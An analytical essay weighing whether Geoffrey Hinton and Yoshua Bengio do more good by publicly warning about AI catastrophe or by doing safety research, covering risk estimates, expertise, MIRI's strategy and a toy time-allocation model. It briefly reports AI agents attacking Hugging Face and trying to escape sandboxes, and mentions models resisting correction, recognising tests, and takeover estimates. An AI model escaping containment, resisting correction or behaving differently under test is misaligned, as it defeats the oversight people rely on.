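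Hinton and Huang disagree less about policy than their quarrel suggests. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that in the same interview Huang backed outside safety auditors and said that if laboratories can't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". Hinton also wants outside evaluators, but he wants companies to prove that a system is safe before they release it, while Huang thinks existing law can deal with unsafe products.

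### What a 10 to 20% estimate can mean

Huang is right that Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20% doesn't come from a model or dataset, and Hinton agrees. He told CNN in August 2026 that estimates like his are a "wild guess". *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he is confident only that the figure is above 1% and below 99%. In 2024 he said that his own view was above 50%, and that he quotes 10 to 20% to allow for the people he knows who think the risk is lower.

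People can check a weather forecaster's 10% predictions by counting whether it rained on about one in ten of those days. They can't check an estimate of the chance of human extinction this way, because extinction can happen at most once and no one would survive to record it. A figure like Hinton's can only be a degree of belief, which other people can use to see roughly how worried he is and compare their own worry with his.

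A degree of belief is more useful if its owner breaks it into steps. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that AI far smarter than people arrives in the next few decades, a 40% chance that it would then try to take control, and a 50% chance that it would succeed:

0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.16, or 16%

Someone who agrees with every estimate except the one for the middle step, and puts that at 4%, gets a total of 1.6%. (Both sets of numbers are invented.) The two people would then know which step to argue about and which experiments might help. Hinton gives reasons for each step but usually gives a number only for the total.

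It is also unclear which event the total refers to. Constantin describes it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades, and Scribner as the chance that it causes societal collapse. In July 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Hinton gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years. These are different events, because society could collapse without humanity dying out, and AI could take control and leave everyone alive and comfortable, as in Hinton's hope for a motherly AI.

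Hinton is more worried than most AI researchers, but many share his concern. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something similarly bad was 5%, and more than a third said 10% or higher. Professional forecasters with excellent records on short-term questions were much less worried. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, they put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. But they also gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

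For many decisions the exact figure doesn't matter. If a safety rule costs $1 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of a disaster that costs $1 trillion, the rule is worth having whenever the risk is above 1%. An estimate of 10% from Hinton therefore supports the rule as well as one of 20% would. But the rule wouldn't be worth having if the true risk were nearer to 0.1%, and a wild guess can't rule that out. His number is good enough to argue for taking the problem seriously, but not for choosing between a pause, a licence and more testing.

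Huang also gave a number, telling CBS that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 (Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). His estimate covers far fewer years than Hinton's, so it is easier to defend, but he didn't offer a model for it either.

Doing research would help Hinton a little here, because someone who runs experiments on when AI systems resist correction has better grounds for the middle step of the calculation. But those experiments test today's models and the question is about much more capable ones, so Bengio's estimate also rests mostly on judgement.

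### Does knowing neural networks qualify him?

The software engineer Bryan Cantrill (2026) objects more generally in *Fool's Expertise* that Hinton was wrong about radiologists because he was speaking far outside his field, and that he is making the same mistake about catastrophe. A catastrophe usually involves a long chain of causes, and understanding one link doesn't mean understanding the chain. Cantrill points out that American investigators send experts in many subjects to a plane crash.

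The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls this problem epistemic trespassing in a 2019 paper of that name. A trespasser is an expert who judges questions in another field without the evidence or skills of that field's experts. One of Ballantyne's examples is Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel Prizes who made sweeping claims for vitamin C as a medicine. Experts are prone to this because they carry the confidence they earned in one subject into another, where they lack the knowledge to see their mistakes.

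Ballantyne also recognises that many important questions are hybrids that no single field can answer. Loss of control is clearly one of these. Hinton is an expert on how capable AI will become and what goals training might give it. He is an intelligent layman on whether a company would notice in time, which is a question for security engineers, and on whether governments would act, which is a question for people who study governments.

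But that is true of everyone else in the argument, including Cantrill. He recommends *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study by the research organisation RAND. RAND consulted 11 of its own experts on subjects such as nuclear weapons, biotechnology and climate change, and found that killing everyone would be extremely hard for an AI, though it could not rule this out. It consulted no AI experts because it wanted to avoid predicting what AI will be able to do. The study therefore leaves out Hinton's area of expertise, while his interviews mostly leave out the subjects RAND's experts know about. The study also covers only extinction, not loss of control.

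Ballantyne recommends that experts be more modest outside their own fields and work with people in those fields. The *International AI Safety Report*, with its many nominated experts, is a better model for this than an interview. Hinton could apply some of this advice himself by telling audiences which parts of the argument he knows from his own work and which he learned from others.

Hinton would still be speaking outside his expertise on politics if he returned to research, since he would learn nothing about parliaments from a new result about neural networks. Bengio goes just as far outside his own expertise when he discusses licences and insurance.

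### Yann LeCun's disagreement

Yann LeCun works in the same field as Hinton, so his views can't be dismissed as an outsider's. He has left Meta and founded a company, AMI Labs. The headline of Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, fairly describes his position.

LeCun explained his reasons in Seoul in October 2026, according to the Korean news site iNews24. He said that outside mathematics and software, current AI mostly reproduces existing human knowledge. It doesn't understand the physical world well enough to predict what will happen next, and doing so will take a new kind of system. He also said that progress comes gradually and in many areas, so no superhuman AI will suddenly appear and take over. He thinks that with proper safety standards, AI is safer to develop than a jet aircraft.

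Hinton accepts part of this. He told Zhao that an AI learns about the world much more efficiently if it can see things and move them around. But he thinks language alone can be enough. His example was a language model that learns to play a game from lists of moves and forms something like a model of the board without ever seeing one.

LeCun's exception for mathematics and software is a large one. An AI can break into a computer without understanding how a cup falls off a table, and the agents needed only software to attack Hugging Face. LeCun blames such incidents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test AI (Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). Better containment would probably have prevented the attack, but leaky sandboxes don't explain why the agents tried to get out.

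Hinton and LeCun may agree more about the solution than about the danger. In 2025, Hinton proposed giving AI maternal instincts. LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of his longstanding argument that engineers should build goals and guardrails into the system's design.

Counting only active researchers would leave the disagreement roughly as it is. LeCun, who disagrees with Hinton, still does research, but so do Bengio and Stuart Russell, who agree with Hinton. Michael I. Jordan, a founder of modern machine learning who now works in Paris, calls superintelligence a science-fiction term (Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*).

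### Keeping up after retirement

Companies now train models by reinforcement learning to reason at length and to act as agents, which they had barely begun to do when Hinton left Google in 2023. His knowledge of how companies train and test their latest models goes out of date much faster than his point about copies of a model pooling what they learn, which will hold for as long as people build AI from neural networks.

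Hinton keeps up partly by trying the models himself. He told Zhao that he asked GPT-5 whether Geoffrey Hinton had won the Nobel Prize, and it answered no. When he told it to try again, it replied that he was confusing the Nobel with the Turing Award. It corrected its answer only after searching the web. He thought GPT-5 was better than GPT-4 but still found it disappointing, which suggests that he does not treat every release as a step towards doom.

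Chatting with a model shows what it can do but reveals little about how the company trained it or how it behaves in the cases that matter most. Hinton has other sources, including the experiments he gets GPT to run for him, the papers he signs with people at the companies, and his many former students and colleagues. But he no longer takes students, who are often an older professor's best way of hearing about new work.

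Active professors also have limited knowledge of the most advanced models, because those models are inside a few companies. A university researcher who publishes every month may know less about them than a retired one with friends at OpenAI.

This complaint depends more than the others on Hinton having stopped research, and it applies more to his solutions than to his warning. The case for worrying has changed slowly since 2023, while work on how to control AI has changed quickly. Hinton made his maternal instincts proposal while admitting that he hadn't read all the literature. Somebody working on the problem every day would have known which parts of the proposal other people had already tried.

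### "A corrupt, senile felon"

Hinton first criticized Donald Trump over policy. In December 2025 he said that the technology lobby had influenced Trump, and that trying to prevent any regulation of AI was "crazy" (The Daily Beast, *‘Godfather of AI’ Sounds Alarm on Trump’s ‘Crazy’ Tech Strategy*). In June 2026 he told Callaway (*Geoffrey Hinton*, 2026) that Trump was doing everything he could to undermine American science, mainly by attacking universities and keeping out foreign students. That October, in the Guardian interview in which he answered Huang, he called Trump "a corrupt, senile felon".

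He also said in that interview that Trump understands "almost nothing" about AI. This criticism is relevant because Trump decides much of American AI policy, and Hinton is well placed to make it. But Hinton isn't a doctor, so he isn't qualified to diagnose Trump as "senile."

Hinton's insult to Trump got the attention. The American news site Common Dreams headlined its story *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* (2026) and mentioned the risk of extinction further down. Its readers are mostly on the left, so many of them probably enjoyed the remark and already distrusted the AI companies.

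Hinton probably lost little influence with Trump, who had already rejected calls for more regulation. The remark may hurt him more with Republican voters and legislators, many of whom share his unease about AI. Experiments with political posts suggest that they will now trust him less on other subjects. A Republican senator who quotes Hinton in support of a bill must expect someone to bring up what Hinton said about the president. While Trump is president, a federal AI law needs either his signature or two-thirds of both houses of Congress, so its supporters need Republicans.

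Outside the United States it may have cost him almost nothing. He spoke to the leaders of the EU a month later.

Hinton can reply that he is a private citizen, that he says openly what he thinks, and that he considers Trump a danger in his own right. These replies are reasonable, but they don't solve the senator's problem.

Retirement indirectly gives Hinton more freedom to speak than Bengio has. Bengio has a laboratory with staff, government money and partners to protect, and anyone who runs such a place learns to be careful when talking about heads of state. Hinton has no laboratory that could be punished for what he says. Leaving Google when he did let him speak freely about AI, and he has the same freedom on every other subject.

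### Who gains from a warning?

Huang also suspects the motives of AI leaders who talk about the end of the world. He told CBS that they "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" and suggested that they want relief from existing laws. He was talking about company heads such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, not about Hinton. They do have something to gain, since a reputation for building dangerously powerful AI can attract customers, and rules that a rich company can afford to follow may keep out a poorer one. But Huang sells the chips they all use, and a slowdown would hurt Nvidia, so he also has something to gain from reassuring people.

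In November 2026, just before Anthropic went public, more than a thousand people signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers complained that it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Two days later, Kennedy reported that Hinton was pleased Anthropic was warning people about its own technology. Anthropic's warning could be sincere and useful even if the company was behaving badly.

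Jordan is suspicious of people who resign in protest, too. He says that when young staff leave AI companies and issue a warning, they claim to be giving up money but already have their stock options.

Hinton has much less to gain than any of these people, though he has some financial interests. In 2013 Google paid $44 million for the small company he had started with his students Ilya Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, and then employed him for ten years. He was an early investor in the Canadian AI company Cohere, and in May 2023, just after leaving Google, he said he would keep those shares. As a private citizen, he doesn't have to disclose what he owns today. Shares in AI companies would probably lose value if governments did what he asks, which makes his warnings more believable. His forthcoming book, *Smarter Than Us*, gives him an interest in the other direction, because a book about the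 dangers of AI sells better when people are frightened. This interest seems small, since he was already rich and had been saying the same things for three years.

This independence helps people to trust Hinton's honesty, but not his competence, and a listener needs both. What a warning is worth depends on how much likelier the speaker is to give it if the danger is real than if it isn't. Take a listener who thinks there is a 10% chance that a serious danger exists, and three people who might warn about it. (The numbers are invented.)

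| Speaker | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it isn't | Listener's belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and well informed | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| Well informed, but gains from the warning | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| Independent, but out of date | 60% | 40% | 14% |

Warnings from the company head and the out-of-date professor change the listener's mind by the same small amount. The company head knows the facts but might give the warning even if it were false, and the professor, though completely honest, can't tell very well whether it is true.

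Hinton belongs somewhere between the top and bottom rows, and different audiences will place him differently. Most of the public see a Nobel Prize winner with nothing to sell. An engineer at an AI company is more likely to ask what Hinton has learned about the latest models since 2023, and from whom.

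## Which role adds more

A voter who trusts Hinton because of his Nobel Prize and an engineer who doubts his knowledge of the latest models may both be right about him. How much good he does also depends on who would have spoken in his place. Similarly, how much Bengio adds depends on what his laboratory's staff and donors would have done without it.

### Who would have done it instead?

Hinton's argument wasn't new in 2023. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, had made much the same case for about two decades, and few politicians had listened. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI, wrote that public statements by Hinton and Bengio "seemed pivotal" in getting people to take the risk of extinction more seriously, including people in machine learning. His testimony is useful because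 he could have claimed the credit for MIRI. But he also mentioned ChatGPT and an article by Yudkowsky that was Time's most visited page for a week. He also named Hinton and Bengio together, and Bengio had signed the letter calling for a pause before Hinton left Google, so one eminent scientist would have warned the public even if Hinton had stayed quiet.

By September 2026, people no longer had to be eminent scientists for their warnings about AI to reach a large audience. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) gives the age of Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that month, as 27. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw Coxon's posts. Eminent scientists were also giving warnings. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development.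 The signers included chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, called this a preference cascade in *AI 185 Preference Cascade*. In a cascade, people start to say what they already thought privately because others have said it first. The early speakers take the biggest risk and make it easier for everyone else to speak, so Hinton may deserve some credit for Coxon's audience. Nobody knows how much, because three more years of progress in AI would have alarmed many of the same people anyway.

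Bengio's contribution to LawZero is also smaller than everything LawZero does. Michael Cohen and colleagues had already published the theorem behind its cautious decision rule. Many of its staff would have worked on AI safety somewhere else. If 40 people would otherwise have done work worth 80% as much, bringing them together adds as much as eight new researchers. (The 80% is invented.)

Bengio probably made the most difference by attracting funding, though some of it might have gone to AI safety without him. The Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn already funded AI safety, so their support for LawZero may have left less for other safety groups. Canada and Germany would probably have spent their money on something other than controlling AI.

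### Is Hinton too old for research?

Hinton told Zhao that he was too old for further research. Two studies of prize winners offer a rough check on this.

*Prizes and Productivity* (Borjas and Doran, 2013) compared 47 winners of the Fields Medal, the top prize in mathematics, with 43 mathematicians who had won other major prizes and whose early work was also highly cited. Both groups published three to four papers a year until the medal. Afterwards, the medallists' output fell by about 24% relative to the others. They also had fewer big successes and took on slightly fewer students.

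The medal goes only to people of about 40 or younger, so old age can't explain the drop. About half of it came from medallists trying unfamiliar subjects, where a paper takes longer to write. This is fairly encouraging for AI safety, because a prize seems to free people to change subject, even if the change slows them down at first. A neural network researcher has to make such a change to work on controlling AI.

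*Impact of major awards on the subsequent work of their recipients* (Nepomuceno, Bayer and Ioannidis, 2023) covers 72 Nobel laureates in the sciences, whose average age of 66 is closer to Hinton's. It compares each laureate's papers from the three years up to the prize with those from the second to fourth years after it, counting citations over equal periods. For the median laureate, the later papers received 80.5 fewer citations. The number of papers hardly changed.

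The median loss was 660 citations for the 17 laureates aged 42 to 57 and 49 for the 53 who were older. This doesn't support Hinton's explanation, because the oldest laureates should have lost the most if age were the cause. It doesn't show that age protects anyone either, since the younger group is small and may have had more citations to lose. Nepomuceno and colleagues had no comparison group of scientists without prizes. They suggest several possible causes, including new subjects, a return to normal after exceptional success, and the time laureates spend on public speaking and advocacy. Warning the public might therefore be one reason a laureate does less research, as well as an alternative to doing research.

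Hinton is 78, older than most of these laureates. He published a new learning method, the forward-forward algorithm, at 75, a few months before he left Google. AI can now run experiments for him. He could probably still contribute to a research project if he wanted to.

Age is a reasonable objection to founding a laboratory that will need its founder for a decade. Stuart Russell's centre took nine years after its founding to produce an assistant that worked in Minecraft. If a new laboratory took as long, Hinton would be 87 by then, whereas Bengio was 61 when he launched LawZero. But age is a weak objection to spending a day a week in someone else's laboratory.

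### What a famous name does for a paper

Hinton's name on a paper could help it even if he contributed little of the work. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, measured this effect with a finance paper by Vernon Smith, who won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known researcher at the same university. (Smith was in his nineties by then, which is another reason to doubt that 78 is too old.)

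A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Each invitation named only Smith, only Inoua, or neither. Among those who replied, 38.5% agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith, compared with 28.5% when it named Inoua.

The larger effect was on what reviewers thought of the paper. To measure this, Huber and colleagues used reviewers who had accepted an anonymous invitation and saw a name only on the manuscript:

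| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 18.6% | 59% |

A paper that had to get past two reviewers who decided independently would have about a 60% chance under Smith's name and about a 12% chance under Inoua's. Reviewers who saw Smith's name agreed more often that the data supported the conclusions, though the data and conclusions were the same. Huber and colleagues think the most likely explanation is a halo effect, in which people assume that a distinguished author's new work is good because the author's earlier work was.

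A founder's fame is a big advantage for a new research agenda. Most new ideas fail because nobody looks at them closely, but a famous founder attracts readers who will tolerate a rough first version, which LawZero's early theory needed.

The same leniency would help a bad agenda survive. If the probabilities in LawZero's safety case turned out to be much larger than Bengio thinks, reviewers who admired him might be slower to say so. Donors and ministers may be even easier to impress, because they know less about the subject. Hinton's idea about maternal instincts also benefits from his reputation, since a graduate student who proposed it without a training method would have received little attention.

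One paper in finance can't show how large the effect is in computer science, where the main conferences hide authors' names from reviewers. But AI researchers usually post papers under their own names first, and reviewers would recognise Scientist AI. A famous founder can compensate for the effect by paying capable sceptics to attack the work and by announcing beforehand which result would count as failure.

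### MIRI's turn from research to warning

MIRI switched roles in the opposite direction from Bengio, at almost the same time. Its founders set it up in 2000 to build AI smarter than people as quickly as possible, because they thought greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky soon decided this was wrong, and for much of the next two decades MIRI worked on alignment. In January 2024 Bourgon announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. He gave several reasons:

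- A line of research that MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed" by the end of 2020.
- He no longer expected anyone to solve alignment in time, and thought most people in the field were working on the wrong problems.
- The public and politicians had taken the danger more seriously in 2023 than MIRI expected. At a Senate forum, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking the guests how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

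Bourgon thought the new plan was very unlikely to work too, but that the alternatives were worse.

Gretta Duleba, who ran communications at MIRI, set out the aim in its communications strategy that May. MIRI would try to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development, and would say so bluntly even when advisers recommended tact. It was already short of Yudkowsky's time and energy, and wanted another spokesperson.

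By December 2025, MIRI had a bestseller, interviews with millions of views, a draft international agreement, and members of Congress who said the book had affected their thinking (MIRI 2025). It still supported a little alignment research. Its first fundraiser in six years raised $3.4 million of a $6 million target. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, then gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. These results suggest that readers and donors liked the new strategy, but MIRI said it was too early to judge the book's effect.

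Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the change. In a note to Bourgon's announcement, Lisa Thiergart wrote that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term. She thought government science advisers and AI company leaders needed strong technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, more than public appeals. One reader objected that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many with similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was too hard. Another worried that MIRI would lose credibility if alignment later seemed to make progress.

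Bengio began the work that became LawZero that spring. He and MIRI had seen the same events that year and drawn opposite conclusions. Both choices could have been right. MIRI had spent years on its technical ideas and lost faith in them, so by its own estimate it gave up little by doing less research. Bengio had signed a letter that the companies ignored, and he had a technical idea he wanted to try.

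### The case for warning

Many people can do useful research on AI safety, while very few can get a meeting with a head of government. If a good researcher gives up a place in a laboratory, another usually takes it. But when Hinton turns down an invitation to address 27 European leaders, his replacement may talk about competitiveness instead of the dangers of AI.

The most detailed version of this case is *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay by the head of CeSIA, a French think tank on AI safety. It argues that companies and governments already know of many good safety practices but don't apply them. The author estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. In 2023, senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI: 84 with industry, 12 with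 campaigners and other civil society groups, and one with academics.

The essay also answers the complaint that one more warning is redundant. Researchers value novelty, but politicians tend to act when several independent people tell them the same thing. The essay cites experiments in which a ten-minute doorstep conversation shifted voters' attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. If one conversation has such a small effect, officials need many. This assumes that the effects add up, but the tenth conversation may do much less than the first. Conversations with voters may also be a poor guide to meetings with ministers.

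The author illustrates how much political will could matter with estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world continues roughly as it is, and about 19% with a strong international agreement. By those estimates, raising the chance of such an agreement by one percentage point would cut the risk by about a quarter of a percentage point, an enormous achievement for one person. The estimates are personal judgements, and Greenblatt's earlier figure for the scenario with an agreement was 7%.

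The author has a declared interest in the conclusion, because CeSIA does this kind of advocacy. The essay claims that US groups employ about 3.6 researchers for each advocate, but this ratio compares people who study AI policy with people who promote it, so it doesn't show that too many people are working on how to build controllable AI. The author concedes that nobody knows how to reliably align a superintelligence.

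### The argument about money

Donors have had a similar argument. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead*, points out that Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI, received a $36.6 million grant, while the political arm of the Center for AI Safety spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025. The post compares this with more than $100 million of lobbying by the AI industry.

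The gap is real but probably smaller than that. The industry's figure seems to include technology companies' lobbying on subjects other than AI. The post also mentions another safety group that got $20 million from Anthropic, and a commenter pointed out several large policy grants that the author had missed.

The gap exists partly because American charities may do only limited lobbying, and donations to groups that may lobby freely aren't tax-deductible. The largest funders also worry that paying for political fights would hurt their reputations. *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a summary of a series of posts from 2025, adds that many good policy ideas are "orphaned", with nobody to work out the details or promote them.

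More lobbyists are needed, but a Nobel Prize winner like Hinton may not be the best person for the job. The work involves drafting amendments and seeing the same official every month, which he seems unlikely to enjoy. He could help most by championing one of the policies that have no advocate and by getting the lobbyists into meetings they couldn't arrange without him.

### The case for research

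Warnings become less valuable as more people give them. In its autumn 2026 updates, MIRI described the global conversation on AI as having begun, after Coxon resigned and more than a thousand employees of AI companies called for a possible slowdown. Someone who still hasn't heard that AI might be dangerous probably won't learn it from one more interview.

Governments also need methods they can adopt. A minister who accepts everything Hinton says can require companies to test their models, but somebody has to invent a test that a clever model can't recognise as a test. Thiergart similarly argued that safety standards need measurements that don't yet exist. Orphaned policies are a partial answer, since rules on reporting incidents or protecting whistleblowers need no scientific breakthrough, although a licence that depends on proof of safety would need one.

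Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. A warning can help win time to find one, but the company will be no safer at the end of that time if nobody uses it for research.

Greenblatt's estimates also support this. According to the CeSIA essay, an international agreement would reduce the risk partly by giving people time to apply technical safety work. The author attributes this benefit to political will, but some of it depends on researchers having safety work to apply.

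The essay also argues for advocacy on the grounds that AI will increasingly do the research but can't build agreement among people. This argument has some force, since AI agents already do a lot of research. But someone still has to decide which questions the agents work on and whether to believe their answers, and it would be rash to leave those decisions to the systems whose safety is in doubt. If AI makes each researcher more productive, a scientist with good judgement might also achieve more by returning to research.

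### Dividing one scientist's time

A scientist can take on both roles, and a simple model shows when combining them makes sense. Its formula and numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose someone spends a share *t* of their working time on warning and the rest on research, and the good they do is

value = W√t + r√(1 − t)

W is what a year spent only on warning would achieve, and r is what a year spent only on research would achieve. Both exclude what other people would have done anyway. The square roots mean that the first month in either role does more good than the twelfth.

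The best split is the one where an extra hour would do equal good in either role:

t = W² / (W² + r²)

If W and r are both 1, the scientist should spend half the time on each role. The value is then √0.5 + √0.5, or about 1.41, compared with 1 for either role alone. Splitting the time is better because returns diminish, so the first hours in each role add the most.

Now suppose the scientist is three times as good at warning, so W is 3 and r is still 1. The best split is 90% warning and 10% research, and it's worth 3.16. Warning alone is worth 3, so the research adds only about 5%.

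A tenth of someone's time might be enough to advise a research group, but not to run a laboratory. If the laboratory needs at least 40%, the best available split is 60% warning and 40% research:

3 × √0.6 + √0.4 = 2.32 + 0.63 = 2.96

That is slightly worse than warning alone. With these numbers, founding a laboratory is worthwhile only if it takes less than 36% of the founder's time. Hiring a good manager would help. LawZero, for instance, has an executive director as well as Bengio.

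W also changes over time. If many other people started issuing warnings and W fell from 3 to 1.5 as a result, the 60–40 split would be worth 1.79, compared with 1.5 for warning alone. The same scientist would then do more good by founding the laboratory, even if their research skill had not improved.

So far the model treats the two roles as separate, but doing research may change how far people believe a warning. One way to include this is to add c√(t(1 − t)), which is zero for anyone who has only one role. If c is positive, research makes the warnings more convincing. If c is negative, it makes them less so. With W = 3, r = 1 and a laboratory that needs 40% of the founder's time, the results are:

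| c | Value of the 60–40 split | Value of warning alone | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.20 | 3.00 | Both roles |
| 0 | 2.96 | 3.00 | Warning alone |
| −0.5 | 2.71 | 3.00 | Warning alone |

The two roles are so close that the laboratory adds more if c is only about 0.09. When W and r are both 1, the sign of c matters much less, and an even split adds more than either role alone unless c is below about −0.83.

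For engineers and government advisers, c is probably positive, because a working researcher can answer their questions and describe recent results. It could be negative for people who suspect a founder exaggerates the danger to raise money. A founder may also have to be more polite about governments that fund the laboratory. Nobody has measured c, because the experiments on advocacy haven't compared scientists who still do research with those who have stopped.

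The model leaves out how long the benefits last. A laboratory can keep working after its founder retires, while an interview soon drops out of the news. But a law that a warning helped to pass might last longer than either.

### Who should do which

In May 2023, nearly everything favoured Hinton choosing public warning over research. Few scientists of his standing were warning the public, he was retiring anyway, and he had no technical plan for controlling AI. In the model's terms, his W was high and his r was low.

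His W is lower now because so many others are warning, but his r hasn't obviously risen. Warning is probably still his better role. He would add more by spending less time on podcasts and more with people who wouldn't agree to see anyone else, and by asking them for one specific policy. If he wants to do some research too, advising an existing laboratory would take much less time than founding one.

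Bengio's situation favours research more. He has a method he wants to test, people who can work on it, and governments willing to fund it. He was also young enough to plan for several more years of work. Other people can give his warnings more easily than they could in 2023, though a government that wants to license AI will still find it useful to hear from someone who is trying to build a safe version.

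W is small for most researchers, who have neither man's fame. Someone aged 35 with a promising idea about testing AI systems should probably work on it. Coxon is an exception, because someone who has just seen how a company trains its models knows things a professor doesn't. That advantage fades within a year or two, which is a reason to speak soon after leaving the company and then go back to research.

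Timing matters for famous scientists too. In the weeks after an accident, officials want explanations and may be ready to act, so a laboratory's founder might sensibly put other work aside to talk to them. Once a government starts writing detailed rules, it needs tests and thresholds more than speeches.

The time left before AI becomes dangerous could matter more than all of this. If it is two years, research that takes nine will be too late unless a warning first persuades governments to slow AI down. If it is twenty, a scientist who gives up work on a promising method to do interviews may achieve far less than by continuing the research.
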